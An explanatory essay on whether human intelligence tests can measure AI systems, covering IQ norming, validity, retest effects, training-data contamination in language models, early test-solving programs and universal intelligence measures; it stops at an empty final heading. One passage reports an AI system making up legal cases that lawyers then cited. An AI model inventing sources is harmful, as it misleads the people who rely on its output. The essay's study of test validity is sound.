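# Intelligence tests for AI systems, and the problem of training on similar material

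## Intelligence tests, and what a machine's score would have to show

An intelligence test is a standard set of problems that psychologists use to estimate a person's general reasoning ability. The problems, or items, range from word definitions to number series to grids of shapes with one cell missing. The total score is usually an IQ, which ranks the test taker among people of the same age on a scale where 100 is average. Clinics, schools, employers and courts have relied on such scores. Since the 1960s researchers have also given the tests to machines, and chatbots now reach or pass the top human scores on some of them.

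A chatbot's score on an intelligence test is harder to interpret than it seems. Psychologists designed the tests for people and checked them on people, who have usually seen little like them before. A chatbot learns from a vast collection of text that may include the test itself, a rewording of it, or thousands of puzzles built on the same pattern.

### How a raw score becomes an IQ

Test developers begin by defining the ability they want to measure. Experts then set out the mental steps that an item should require, writers draft items one at a time, and a panel reviews the items and often sends them back, as Sommer and Arendasy (2025) describe in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*. Developers then try the surviving items on real test takers to find out how hard each one is and how well it separates strong test takers from weak ones.

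The finished test still needs a norm sample, a group of people whose results are used to interpret everyone else's scores. For the 2024 edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-5), the best-known test for adults, the sample was 2,020 Americans aged 16 to 90. Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024) report in *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* that it included 180 people in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each band above that, in proportions close to the US census for sex, ethnicity, education and region. The main score, Full Scale IQ, combines seven subtests, including a vocabulary test, a test made up of grids of shapes, and one in which the test taker listens to a string of digits and repeats them in ascending order.

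The conversion itself is simple:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − sample mean) / sample standard deviation

Suppose that people in one age band get 40 items right on average, with a standard deviation of 8. Someone who gets 56 right is 16 items, or two standard deviations, above the mean, and so has an IQ of 130. If scores follow the normal curve, about 97.7% of people score lower, which is about the 98th percentile. Publishers use tables instead of the formula and convert each subtest separately before combining them, but the result is still a rank among people of the same age. An IQ of 130 therefore does not mean 30% more ability than an IQ of 100.

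Because the rank is within an age group, the same performance earns different scores at different ages. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) gives conversion tables for the children's version of the Wechsler test. On Block Design, in which children copy patterns with coloured blocks, a raw score of 50 converts to 23 for a child who has just turned six and to 18 for a child of eleven and a half. A chatbot has no age, so whoever scores it has to pick a table, and the choice changes the result.

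Scores far above the sample's range mean very little. In an age band of 180 people, the normal curve predicts about four with an IQ above 130 and an average of 0.25 above 145. Raiford and colleagues note that only 16 of the 2,200 children in their norm sample reached 150 on any composite score, and that an IQ of 180 should occur once in 20 million. A figure like 180 therefore comes from the assumed shape of the curve, since hardly anyone in the sample scored near it. The test also has too few hard items to separate the highest scorers precisely. For a child of eleven, 28 right answers on the matrix subtest convert to 18 points and 29 convert to 21, so one lucky guess can raise the score by three points, a full standard deviation on the subtest's scale. A program that gets nearly every item right has outscored nearly everyone in the sample, and a more exact number adds no further information.

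The sample also goes out of date. Americans' raw scores rose for about a century by the equivalent of roughly 3 IQ points per decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect, so old norms inflate new test takers' IQ scores. Winter and colleagues found a slower rise, 1.2 points per decade, when they compared the latest Wechsler norms with the previous ones.

### What the score measures in people

A test is reliable to the extent that its scores are free of random error. The Wechsler scale is very reliable. Winter and colleagues give a reliability of 0.97 (on a range from 0 to 1) for Full Scale IQ, and a correlation of 0.93 between two sittings about a month apart. But a reliable test can still have a consistent error, like a kitchen scale that adds 50 grams to everything.

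Validity is harder to establish. Three American professional bodies have jointly published the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. The *Standards* define validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for a proposed use. Shepard (2016) defends this definition as a consensus that took a century of disagreement to reach. Under it, a test is valid only for a particular interpretation of its scores in a particular group of people. An English vocabulary test might be excellent for children who grew up among English speakers, but *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) repeats an example from 1918 in which it would be absurd to use one to estimate the intelligence of a child who grew up among Spanish speakers.

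Psychologists commonly divide what the tests measure into two parts. Crystallised ability means using acquired knowledge, as in a vocabulary test. Fluid ability means solving unfamiliar problems, and is usually measured with a figural matrix, a three-by-three grid of symbols with the last cell empty. The test taker works out the rules that govern the rows (for instance, that the black rectangles in the first two cells add up to those in the third) and fills the empty cell.

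Many matrix tests offer a set of possible answers, and some people pick the right one by elimination without finding the rule. This shortcut lets them answer correctly without using the ability the item was meant to test. Weber, Jelen and colleagues, in *Rethinking rule diversity in figural matrices*, describe newer versions that prevent this by having people build the missing cell from a set of symbols. Whether an item tests fluid or crystallised ability also depends on the test taker's history. A matrix is an unfamiliar problem for most adults, but a familiar one for someone who writes matrix tests professionally.

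Adding scores for vocabulary, blocks and digits into one number makes sense only because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. The general factor, or *g*, is the single dimension that accounts for much of this correlation. It describes differences between people, and even there it has limits. *Why a single IQ score may not capture your true brainpower* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a large study in which the correlations between skills were weaker among people of higher ability. Machines' abilities may not be correlated in the same way, though some researchers have looked for a general factor in models' scores.

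The case for using IQ in people rests largely on what it predicts. Its correlation with school grades is about 0.5 after statistical corrections. Uncorrected correlations for single subtests are lower; Weber and colleagues cite values of 0.13 to 0.32 between matrix scores and educational outcomes.

Researchers disagree about how strongly intelligence test scores correlate with job performance. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation at 0.51 in 1998. Paul Sackett and colleagues revised it to 0.31 in 2022, and *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which used only data from this century, arrived at 0.22. Much of the dispute concerns one correction. Employers can measure the performance only of people they employ, and if most of these people scored high, the narrow spread of scores lowers the correlation. Schmidt and Hunter reported only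 values that they had scaled up to allow for this and for errors in measuring performance. Sackett and colleagues think earlier summaries scaled the values up too much, so they printed observed and corrected values side by side, as they explain in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends the correction and rejects the lower estimates. Test scores account for about 26% of the variation in performance if the correlation is 0.51, but only about 5% if it is 0.22. Even the lowest estimate, though, comes from people whose test scores and job performance were both measured.

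### Practice and secrecy

Test publishers worried about people knowing the questions in advance long before there were chatbots. Pearson, which publishes the Wechsler tests, treats the questions and answers as trade secrets, sells the tests only to qualified buyers, and forbids anyone to post a recording of a test session on YouTube. Pearson's *Legal Policies* (2021) explains that each test has one expensive version, which has to last 10 to 15 years, and that a leak would ruin it.

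The worry is well founded, because people score higher on a second sitting even without a leak. Sommer and Arendasy summarise several meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many others) in which people who retook the identical test gained an average of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations, or about 6 IQ points. With a different version of the test, the average gain was 0.22 to 0.23 standard deviations, or a little over 3 points. But if the new items differ from the old ones only on the surface, people often gain almost as much as they do from the identical test. Coaching raises scores by 0.33 to 0.64 standard deviations.

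Scharfen, Peters and Holling (2018), in *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, pooled results from 153,185 people and found that scores stopped improving after the third sitting. The size of the gain varies a good deal from test to test. Pallentin, Rummel and Danner (2026), in *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, tested 203 people three times and found a rise of about 10 IQ points with each repeat sitting.

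According to Sommer and Arendasy, the leading explanation for why practice raises scores is that people learn which solution method suits which kind of item. They get better at this sort of test, but the improvement does not seem to carry over to reasoning in general. A practised test taker with an IQ score of 110 may therefore reason no better than an unpractised one with a score of 104.

### How tests get into a language model

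A language model, the program behind a chatbot, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In training, the model predicts each next word or piece of a word in a text, and a computer adjusts the numbers to make the one that actually follows more likely. After this has been done over trillions of words, developers train the model further on worked questions and answers. Most of the text comes from the web, and nobody reads it all first. The web contains puzzle books, practice tests with answer keys, test-preparation forums, and psychology papers that reprint test items. Developers try to remove the tests on which they plan to report scores, mainly by searching for matching strings of text. But paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions of a question can survive such a search, as *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out.

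Contamination is overlap between a system's training data and the test used to judge it. It comes in three kinds, which a single test item can illustrate. The task is to find the next number in the series 2, 6, 12, 20, 30. The gaps are 4, 6, 8 and 10, so the next gap is 12 and the answer is 42.

Exact overlap means that the item itself is in the training data, for example on a web page that includes "2, 6, 12, 20, 30, ?" and the answer, 42. A model can then get the item right by recall.

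Paraphrase overlap occurs when the training data contain a test item in other words or another language. A page might describe a gardener who plants 2 tulips in the first bed, then 6, 12, 20 and 30 in the next four, and give the number for the sixth. A search for the original string would miss this page, even though it reveals the answer just as an exact copy would.

Same-kind overlap is less like cheating, because the training data hold different items built on the same pattern, such as 3, 7, 13, 21, 31 (next comes 43) or 5, 6, 9, 14, 21 (next comes 30), and none of them contains the answer to the test item. But a model trained on thousands of them can learn to continue the pattern in the gaps between numbers, and it will then solve the test item without having to discover anything.

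A model that trains on number series and then solves a new one of the same kind has not cheated, any more than a student who practises them has. Its score is still good evidence that it can continue series with growing gaps. But the score is weaker evidence that the model can work out an unfamiliar rule, which is what people usually have in mind when they quote a score on an intelligence test.

Outsiders cannot check how common such overlap is for most chatbots, because developers keep the training data private. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for items from four tests of reasoning and programming. At least 49.5% of one set of logic puzzles appeared in the data word for word. They also looked for training items that have the same logic as a test item but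 different surface details. This category is slightly wider than paraphrase overlap because it includes problems that are more general but have the same solution. They found at least one such item for 76% of the problems in one programming test and for every problem in another. No single standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

The same researchers then measured the effect by training Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the items in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about short stories. Accuracy on the other half, which the model had not practised, rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. This gain came from same-kind overlap and was as large as the gain on the practised half. In a more realistic trial, with four duplicates of each practised item per 10,000 training examples, three models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on unpractised items than the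 same models trained on clean data. Part of Olmo 3's lead arose because the clean version got worse during training.

### Three conditions

The inference from a score to a capability, for a person or a machine, needs three premises:

1. The items call on the ability in this test taker.
2. The items are new to this test taker.
3. The score predicts how this test taker performs elsewhere.

If all three hold, a high score is good evidence of the ability. If any of them fails, the score is weaker evidence or none, but the test taker may still have the ability.

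The digit subtest of the Wechsler scale shows how the first condition can fail for a machine. A person who hears a string of digits and repeats them in ascending order has to hold them in mind, which is why the subtest measures working memory. A chatbot that receives the digits as text has them in its input the whole time. It can get every item right, but its score would not indicate anything like a person's working memory.

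Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, put the general point in terms of a standard model of test answers:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the score on item *i*, ξ is the ability, αᵢ is how easy the item is regardless of ability, λᵢ is how strongly the item depends on the ability, and εᵢ is noise. Developers estimate α and λ from a human sample. Comparing two groups makes sense only if people with the same ξ have the same distribution of scores in both groups. This property is called measurement invariance. When the chatbot is tested on the digits, α is very high and λ is close to zero, so the values estimated from humans do not apply.

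Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests, and they compare a chatbot's IQ score to a pulse reading from a robot arm. This seems too strong. Their own worked comparison uses a personality questionnaire, and for most intelligence tests nobody has established invariance, which is different from showing that it fails. Establishing it is hard because it requires a sample from a population, and it is unclear what the population of language models is. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 of them, many derived from the same few originals. Meanwhile, a score can still show that a program is able to solve the particular matrices it solved, whatever the score would mean in a person.

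The second condition holds for most people because publishers keep the items secret and people have time to read only so much. A typical adult has seen a handful of matrices. A language model may have been trained on more of them than any psychologist has seen, so the plateau in people's scores after the third sitting is no guide to a model's. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* says that human intelligence tests have no validity for machines, because memorising the similar tests in the training data would be enough for a high score. That conclusion doesn't follow, because it takes further evidence to show that a particular score came from memorising, and researchers can write new items and keep them private. Those items have to pose new kinds of problem, though. Another series with growing gaps would be a familiar problem even if its numbers were new.

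For people, a long record of correlations supports the third condition, though psychologists disagree about how large the correlations are. For machines, experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues show one way it could fail. Accuracy on MuSR rose by about 20 points, while accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because guessing alone would give about 24% and the model had little skill at the puzzles to build on. When they trained the model on reworked programming problems, however, its score on a different programming test rose from 55% to 67%, so some of what it learned did carry over.

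Sühr and colleagues give the bar exam as an example. Language models have taken it, to much publicity, and a judge in Wyoming has sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system made up. A person who passes the exam may be a poor lawyer but will seldom invent precedents. The exam never had to test for this, because people who know the law usually also have the restraint not to make up cases.

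The obvious remedy is to test many systems, as psychologists did with people, and see whether the high scorers also do better at work that looks nothing like the test. A positive correlation would be welcome but would need careful interpretation, because larger models trained on more text tend to do better at almost everything. Two tests can therefore correlate because both track the amount of computing used in training. Sühr and colleagues point out that this may or may not be the same thing as intelligence.

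## Computer programs written to pass IQ tests, 1964 to 2016

Computer programs took intelligence tests for decades before chatbots built on language models existed. Contamination was rarely a problem for these earlier programs because programmers wrote the solution methods by hand, so there was usually no training data that could contain test items. Their scores could still mislead, because an item may not require the same ability from a machine as from a person.

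### Evans's geometric analogies

*A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems* (Evans, 1964) describes ANALOGY, a program that solved a type of question then common in American college tests. Each question shows three line drawings, A, B and C, and the test taker picks which of several other drawings completes the sentence "A is to B as C is to ...". Evans chose these questions partly because many people thought they required considerable intelligence.

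ANALOGY could not take images as input, so Evans wrote out each drawing by hand as a list of coordinates, with straight lines or arcs between the points. The first half of the program separated each drawing into objects and worked out which objects were inside, above or to the left of others, and whether rotating, resizing or reflecting one would produce another. The second half used only this list of relations to search for a rule.

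In one item, drawing A is a triangle with a small rectangle inside it and a dot above. In drawing B the dot has gone and the rectangle is to the left of the triangle. Drawing C is a large shape with a Z inside it and a dot above. The program solved the item in four steps:

1. It matched the objects in A with those in B and wrote a rule: remove the top object, and move the inner object to the left of the outer one.
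2. It compared C with the five possible answers and rejected two, in which the wrong number of objects had disappeared.
3. It loosened the rule just enough to fit each of the three remaining answers. It could pair up the objects in two ways, so this produced six weaker rules.
4. It scored the six by how much of the original rule they kept, and chose the answer that went with the best one: a Z to the left of the large shape.

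Everyone Evans had asked chose the same answer.

The program could also find rules that Evans had not planned for. In another item, a large triangle with a small triangle inside it becomes a large triangle alone, so a circle with a small square inside it should become a circle alone. Evans replaced the circle among the answers with a large square and ran the item again. The program chose the square, because removing the outer object and enlarging the inner one also turns the first triangle drawing into the second. But Evans had decided in advance which relations the program would look for, and working that out is much of the problem for a person looking at an unfamiliar drawing.

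The comparison with school pupils rests on an estimate, because Evans had not yet given ANALOGY a complete test. On tests with 30 of these items, the median score of college-preparatory pupils rose from 17 in ninth grade to 20 in twelfth grade. Evans estimated that ANALOGY would solve 15 to 20 of the 30, and perhaps 25 after some improvements he had in mind. Tomai, Lovett and colleagues report in *A Structure Mapping Model for Solving Geometric Analogy Problems* that half of the examples in Evans's 1968 account of the program used hand-coded inputs, because the first half of the program could not handle the drawings.

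### A student project with an average IQ

Nearly forty years later, Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, reported a much simpler program with a more eye-catching result. The program was about 960 lines of Perl code. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, described it as a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester's work.

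Sanghi and Dowe had gone through a number of IQ tests and found that most questions came in about nine formats. Their program handled three of them: the next number in a series, the next letter in a series, and letters that complete two words. It recognised the format from keywords, such as "what" or "insert" together with "number" or "series". For the word questions, it searched a list of 25,143 words. One question asks which two letters complete "wi.." and also begin "..nt" (one answer is "se", for "wise" and "sent"). A person had to retype this as "2-wi-nt" first, and most other questions also needed some reformatting. When the program could not handle a multiple-choice question, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average score from guessing, which is a fifth of a point with five options.

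Number series show most clearly what such a program does. Take 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, which is an example of one type that Dowe and Hernández-Orallo list. A program might first try a constant gap, but the first two gaps are 2 and 4. It might then try a constant ratio, but 5/3 is not equal to 9/5. Next it could suppose that each number is *a* times the previous one plus *b*. The first three numbers give two equations:

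5 = 3a + b

9 = 5a + b

Subtracting the first from the second gives 4 = 2a, so a = 2 and b = −1. This rule correctly predicts 17 and 33, so the program applies it once more and answers 2 × 33 − 1 = 65.

The same procedure solves 4, 7, 13, 25, 49 and any number of other series that nobody has written down. The remaining types are squares, cubes, and series in which each number is the sum of the previous two, with or without a constant added. None of the types fits 2, 6, 12, 20, 30, although the gaps between its numbers grow by two each time and many people would probably find it easier than the first series.

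The program's average IQ on twelve tests was 96.27. That average is inflated because eight of the tests came from the psychologist Hans Eysenck, and the program averaged about 106 on those. On the other four, which came from websites, it scored 108, 84, 60 and 59. If the Eysenck tests count once instead of eight times, the average falls to about 83. None of the twelve was a clinical test like the Wechsler scale.

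Sanghi and Dowe remark that it would be abnormal to score above 120 on one IQ test and below 50 on another. Their program's scores came fairly close to that spread, ranging from 59 to 112.5. It did well on tests that emphasised mathematics and pattern recognition, and badly on those that required general knowledge or an understanding of language. A single total is justified for people because their scores on different kinds of test are correlated. The program's scores did not show this correlation, and its total depended mainly on how many questions came in formats it could handle.

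Sanghi and Dowe allow that some readers might call the program intelligent, but they offer another explanation, which is that an IQ test is a list of questions with known answers and takes little intelligence to administer. The judge in a Turing test tries to tell a machine from a human through conversation, and can follow up on a suspicious reply. By 2012 Dowe was saying more bluntly that the experiment was meant to show that conventional IQ tests are not for machines.

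### The case for using the tests anyway

Also in 2003, Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski argued for nearly the opposite view, which they called psychometric AI. They wanted researchers to build systems that perform at least solidly on all established and validated tests of mental ability, including tests of creativity and mechanical skill. They also accepted the challenge of tests that were new to their system.

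Bringsjord (2011), in *Psychometric artificial intelligence*, traces the idea to Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI. In 1973 Newell suggested building a single program that would take a standard test such as the Wechsler scale, and that would have to follow the instructions for each task as well as carry it out. Critics had objected that a machine would need special preparation for every task in an IQ test. Bringsjord answers that the broader tests make such preparation very difficult. The Wechsler scale, for example, has a general-knowledge subtest that might include a question about why car makers use rubber for tyres instead of plastic, and it is hard to see how a programmer could write a method for every such question.

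This is a good answer in principle, but researchers mostly kept working on one test at a time. The work that Bringsjord introduced in 2011 included one system for part of a mechanical comprehension test and another for the Wechsler subtest on arranging a story. The broadest system was Peter Turney's PairClass, which learned to solve verbal analogies instead of relying on hand-written knowledge. Turney tried it on seven tests, and it beat the average person on one, a set of synonym questions.

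That same year IBM's program Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. In response, the psychologist Douglas Detterman (2011), in *A challenge to Watson*, offered to have intelligence researchers construct a unique set of tests that would give any computer an actual IQ score. At the first of two levels, programmers could supply data and then write methods for organising it. At the second, they had to supply all the methods before the computer received any data. Detterman would call a computer truly intelligent only if it passed the second level. Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015), in *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?*, take the second level to rule out any method that programmers had specialised for the tests.

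### The reply, and a survey of thirty programs

Detterman doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied that the Perl program already had, at least at the first level, and that it had come closer to the second by passing tests it had not seen beforehand. This is generous to the program, because its programmers had drawn up their list of formats by analysing IQ tests, and the sources they name for that analysis include every source on which they later reported a score. The program had much the same advantage that same-kind overlap gives a language model, except that its programmers supplied the knowledge of the formats.

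Their argument about what Detterman's committee would do next is much better. If the committee assembled tests that the Perl program failed, someone would improve the program, the committee would look for harder items, and the cycle would repeat. Before long the committee would be choosing items because machines fail them. Websites already do this with CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that visitors have to read to prove they are human, and hardly anyone would call reading them an intelligence test.

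The committee also cannot rely on what is known about people. Series completion is closely related to the general factor in humans, and reading distorted letters presumably is not, but in 2012 the series were easier for machines. The Perl program did slightly better than people on the C-test, a set of series whose difficulty Hernández-Orallo had defined mathematically. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that a programmer can write a program that fails the easy items and solves the hard ones, so a difficulty rating from a human sample need not apply to it.

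These are strong reasons not to interpret a machine's score as a human IQ. They do not show that Detterman's second level is a bad test, because the Perl program did not meet the test's conditions.

In *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues summarise their 2016 survey of every computer model they could find that solved intelligence test problems. They found about thirty, half of which had appeared since 2011. Together the models covered geometric analogies, number and letter series, figural matrices, odd-one-out problems, verbal analogies and mechanical comprehension, but very few handled more than one kind of test. One exception, a learning system called gErl, handled three. Researchers often hard-wired part or most of the solution, and many had to use substitute items because the real tests were secret.

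In their survey, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also raise a difficulty for psychometric AI. They describe a "big switch" approach, in which a small program recognises the kind of problem and passes it to a solver written for that kind. Sanghi and Dowe's program is roughly a big switch for three kinds of problem. Someone could extend it to thirty and get a respectable score on a broad test without making any of the solvers more general. A test's breadth therefore helps only if it includes kinds of problem that the programmers did not expect, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend software that generates new kinds of problem as well as new examples of the old ones.

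### Systems that nobody built for the test

The Perl program can continue certain series, and its score is good evidence that it will continue more of them. But a series calls on different abilities in a person and in this program. A person has to find a rule among countless possibilities, whereas the program checks a short list of rules that its programmers had already found. So the first condition fails even when every item is new to the program, and writing more series of the same types would not help.

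The objection is weaker when the solution method was designed for another purpose. Besold and colleagues give the series 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, in which each number is twice the previous one plus one, so the next is 127. The Perl program should solve it, since this is one of the types of series it was written to handle. Researchers have also tried number series on IGOR2, a system that works out small programs from examples, to see whether its general method would work outside the area they had designed it for. If both systems answer 127, the Perl program's answer shows that its programmers anticipated this type of series, while IGOR2's is evidence that a general method extends to a new kind of problem.

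Some cases fall in between. Tomai and colleagues tested a matching program that researchers had already used in many other areas on twenty of Evans's problems. It gave the same answer as ANALOGY on eighteen, solved one that ANALOGY had not, and gave a different but defensible answer on the last. People did less of the work in advance than Evans had, but a person still drew each figure and decided what counted as a single object, and the researchers added a scoring scheme for this task.

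The original objection does not apply to a chatbot, because nobody wrote a list of series types into the model. A similar objection might apply, though, because training on thousands of series could give a model something like the Perl program's list, whether or not its developers intended this. The model would then need to do little more than recognise a familiar type. This possibility needs investigating, because a machine having taken the test does not establish it.

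Finding out whether a model uses a shared ability to solve different kinds of problems is harder than reading a 960-line Perl program. One statistical approach is to test for metric invariance, a weaker kind of measurement invariance that Sühr and colleagues mention. It requires only that each item dep
 on the ability as strongly in models as in people, so the items may still be easier or harder for the models overall. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out another approach: when a model's weights are public, researchers can disable parts of it to find out which ones contribute to an answer. If disabling the parts that matter for number series also damaged reasoning about quite different problems, this would be some evidence of a shared ability, although the shared parts might only process the question.

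When a model's weights are private, outsiders have to rely on its behaviour, which they can test by varying the items and seeing how the answers change. A chatbot that continues 3, 5, 9, 17, 33 but fails on series with equally simple but less common rules would look much like the Perl program.

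## Measures defined for any agent: the C-test and universal intelligence

Difficulty ratings from human samples may not hold for machines. In the late 1990s the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo tried to calculate an item's difficulty from the item itself, without using samples. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later used the same mathematics to define intelligence for any agent, whether a person, an ant or a program.

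### Complexity as the length of a program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A trillion random coin flips almost certainly have no such pattern, so a program that prints them must contain nearly the whole string.

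The length depends on the programming language, but switching from one general-purpose language to another adds at most the length of a program that translates between them. This hardly matters for a very long string, but the translator may be longer than the program itself when the string is only ten letters.

Intelligence tests already rely on a notion of simplicity. Legg and Hutter point out that 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. The expected answer is 10 because people prefer the simplest rule that fits, a principle known as Occam's razor, and Kolmogorov complexity provides a numerical measure of that simplicity.

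### The C-test

Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado's C-test, from 1998, consists of letter series that a computer generated at known levels of complexity. They used a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that the computer scientist Leonid Levin had proposed:

Kt = length of the program + log₂(number of steps it takes to run)

The complexity of a series is the smallest total over all programs that print it. Unlike the original measure, this one can be computed, because once a search has found a program with a total of 12, it needs to try only shorter programs, each for a limited number of steps. The search is still slow. According to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011), finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test meant running more than 2 trillion programs.

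Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, print some of the items. One of complexity 9 is a, d, g, j, where each letter is three places after the last, so the next is m. An item of complexity 12 is:

a, a, z, c, y, e, x, ?

Two series alternate here. The first, third, fifth and seventh letters are a, z, y, x, which run backwards through the alphabet, wrapping from a to z. The second, fourth and sixth are a, c, e, which skip a letter each time, so the eighth letter is g. To keep the answers from being subjective, the test includes only series for which no other rule of similar complexity fits every letter.

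The items range from complexity 7 to 14, because easier ones looked trivial to the test's designers and even they struggled with harder ones. In *C-tests revisited*, Hernández-Orallo (2015) reports that people's accuracy in a preliminary trial was related to the calculated complexity, and that their scores correlated with their results on an IQ test. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call the correlation strong but the trial amateur, and add that many other difficult tasks would also correlate with IQ. Even so, the relationship between complexity and accuracy is notable because complexity is calculated without any human data.

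It is much less informative about machines. Sanghi and Dowe's Perl program, which slightly outscored people on the C-test, solved some of the most complex items. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call its success a "fatal torpedo" for the research plan. Levin's measure is closely related to the time needed to search all possible programs, whereas the Perl program only had to check a short list of rules.

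### Universal intelligence

The C-test also leaves out much of what people mean by intelligence. Legg and Veness consider it incomplete because someone continuing a series never has to explore or find out what an action does. Legg and Hutter therefore drew on dozens of earlier definitions to define intelligence more broadly, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

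An environment here is anything that responds to the agent's actions with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Chess fits the same scheme, with a reward for winning. The definition combines the agent's results in all environments:

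Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent, and π is the agent, meaning a rule that picks an action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, and Σ adds up the results over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards total at most 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
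- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an agent gains most from doing well in simple environments.

Suppose there are only three environments. In the first, the agent earns a reward by pressing the left of two buttons. In the second, it earns one by pressing the button it did not press last time. The third is chess. The complexities and rewards below are invented, and chess would really need far more than 10 bits.

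| | Left button | Switching | Chess | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 2 bits | 3 bits | 10 bits | |
| Weight | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/1024 | |
| Chess program | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Simple learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.288 |
| Learner that remembers its last press | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.338 |

For the simple learner the sum is 0.9/4 + 0.5/8 + 0 = 0.288. The chess program has the lowest score, as Legg and Hutter intended. They argue that Deep Blue, IBM's world-champion-level chess computer, would have very low universal intelligence because it could only play chess.

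AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment it might be in, weights each by how simple it is and how well it fits what has happened so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. Legg and Hutter were less sure how well people would score, because human brains are specialised for human senses. They wondered whether some learning algorithms might score about as well as people.

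### Twenty people and a simple learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tested this by giving 20 staff and doctoral students from a university department a game on a small network of three to nine cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved through the cells in fixed repeating patterns and left positive or negative rewards behind them. The player had to work out which character was which and where to go. The symbols were deliberately meaningless, so that nothing like a skull and crossbones would give players a clue. Each person made 350 moves over seven rounds.

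The experiment compared people with Q-learning, a standard algorithm from 1989 that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation and updates the table as it receives rewards. Both played the same rounds. On a scale from −1 to 1, where random play averages 0, Q-learning averaged 0.259 and people averaged 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant.

People and the Q-learning program both tended to earn lower rewards as complexity increased. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the patterns that Good and Evil followed. Its correlation with reward was −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in people's rewards and 20% of the variation in the program's.

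Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded from Q-learning's equal score that the test was probably not general enough, not that Q-learning was as intelligent as the university staff who took it. They suspected the choice of environments, which gave most of the probability to very simple patterns and left no room for rich interaction or for building on earlier knowledge. Legg and Veness also suspect that these patterns suited algorithms. The third of the three conditions fails here, because Q-learning's equal score does not predict equal performance at the other things university staff can do.

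Insa-Cabrera and colleagues hoped the small experiment would start a new discipline, which they suggested calling universal psychometrics. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, defines it as the evaluation of cognitive features in humans, other animals, computers, hybrids and groups of any of these.

### Random programs as test items

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula. Their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) uses random programs as environments, written in BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols in its standard form. A computer picks random bits until it has a complete program, which then takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. A particular 20-bit program comes up half as often as a particular 19-bit one, so the sampling applies the weighting without anyone having to calculate a program's complexity.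 The agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sample.

They tested each agent on 10,000 sampled programs, except for the slowest, MC-AIXI, which is a practical approximation of AIXI. With 100,000 moves per environment, the agents ranked as expected. An agent that acted at random scored zero, one that tracked only the average reward of each action did better, three versions of Q-learning came next, and MC-AIXI came top. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI lost ground because it learned slowly.

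This is encouraging, but Legg and Veness judged the test only by whether it ranked the agents in the expected order. MC-AIXI's first place is weak support, since it approximates the agent that has the maximum score by definition. They also did not compare AIQ with performance on anything other than BF programs, so the experiment does not show whether the third condition is met.

### Objections and replies

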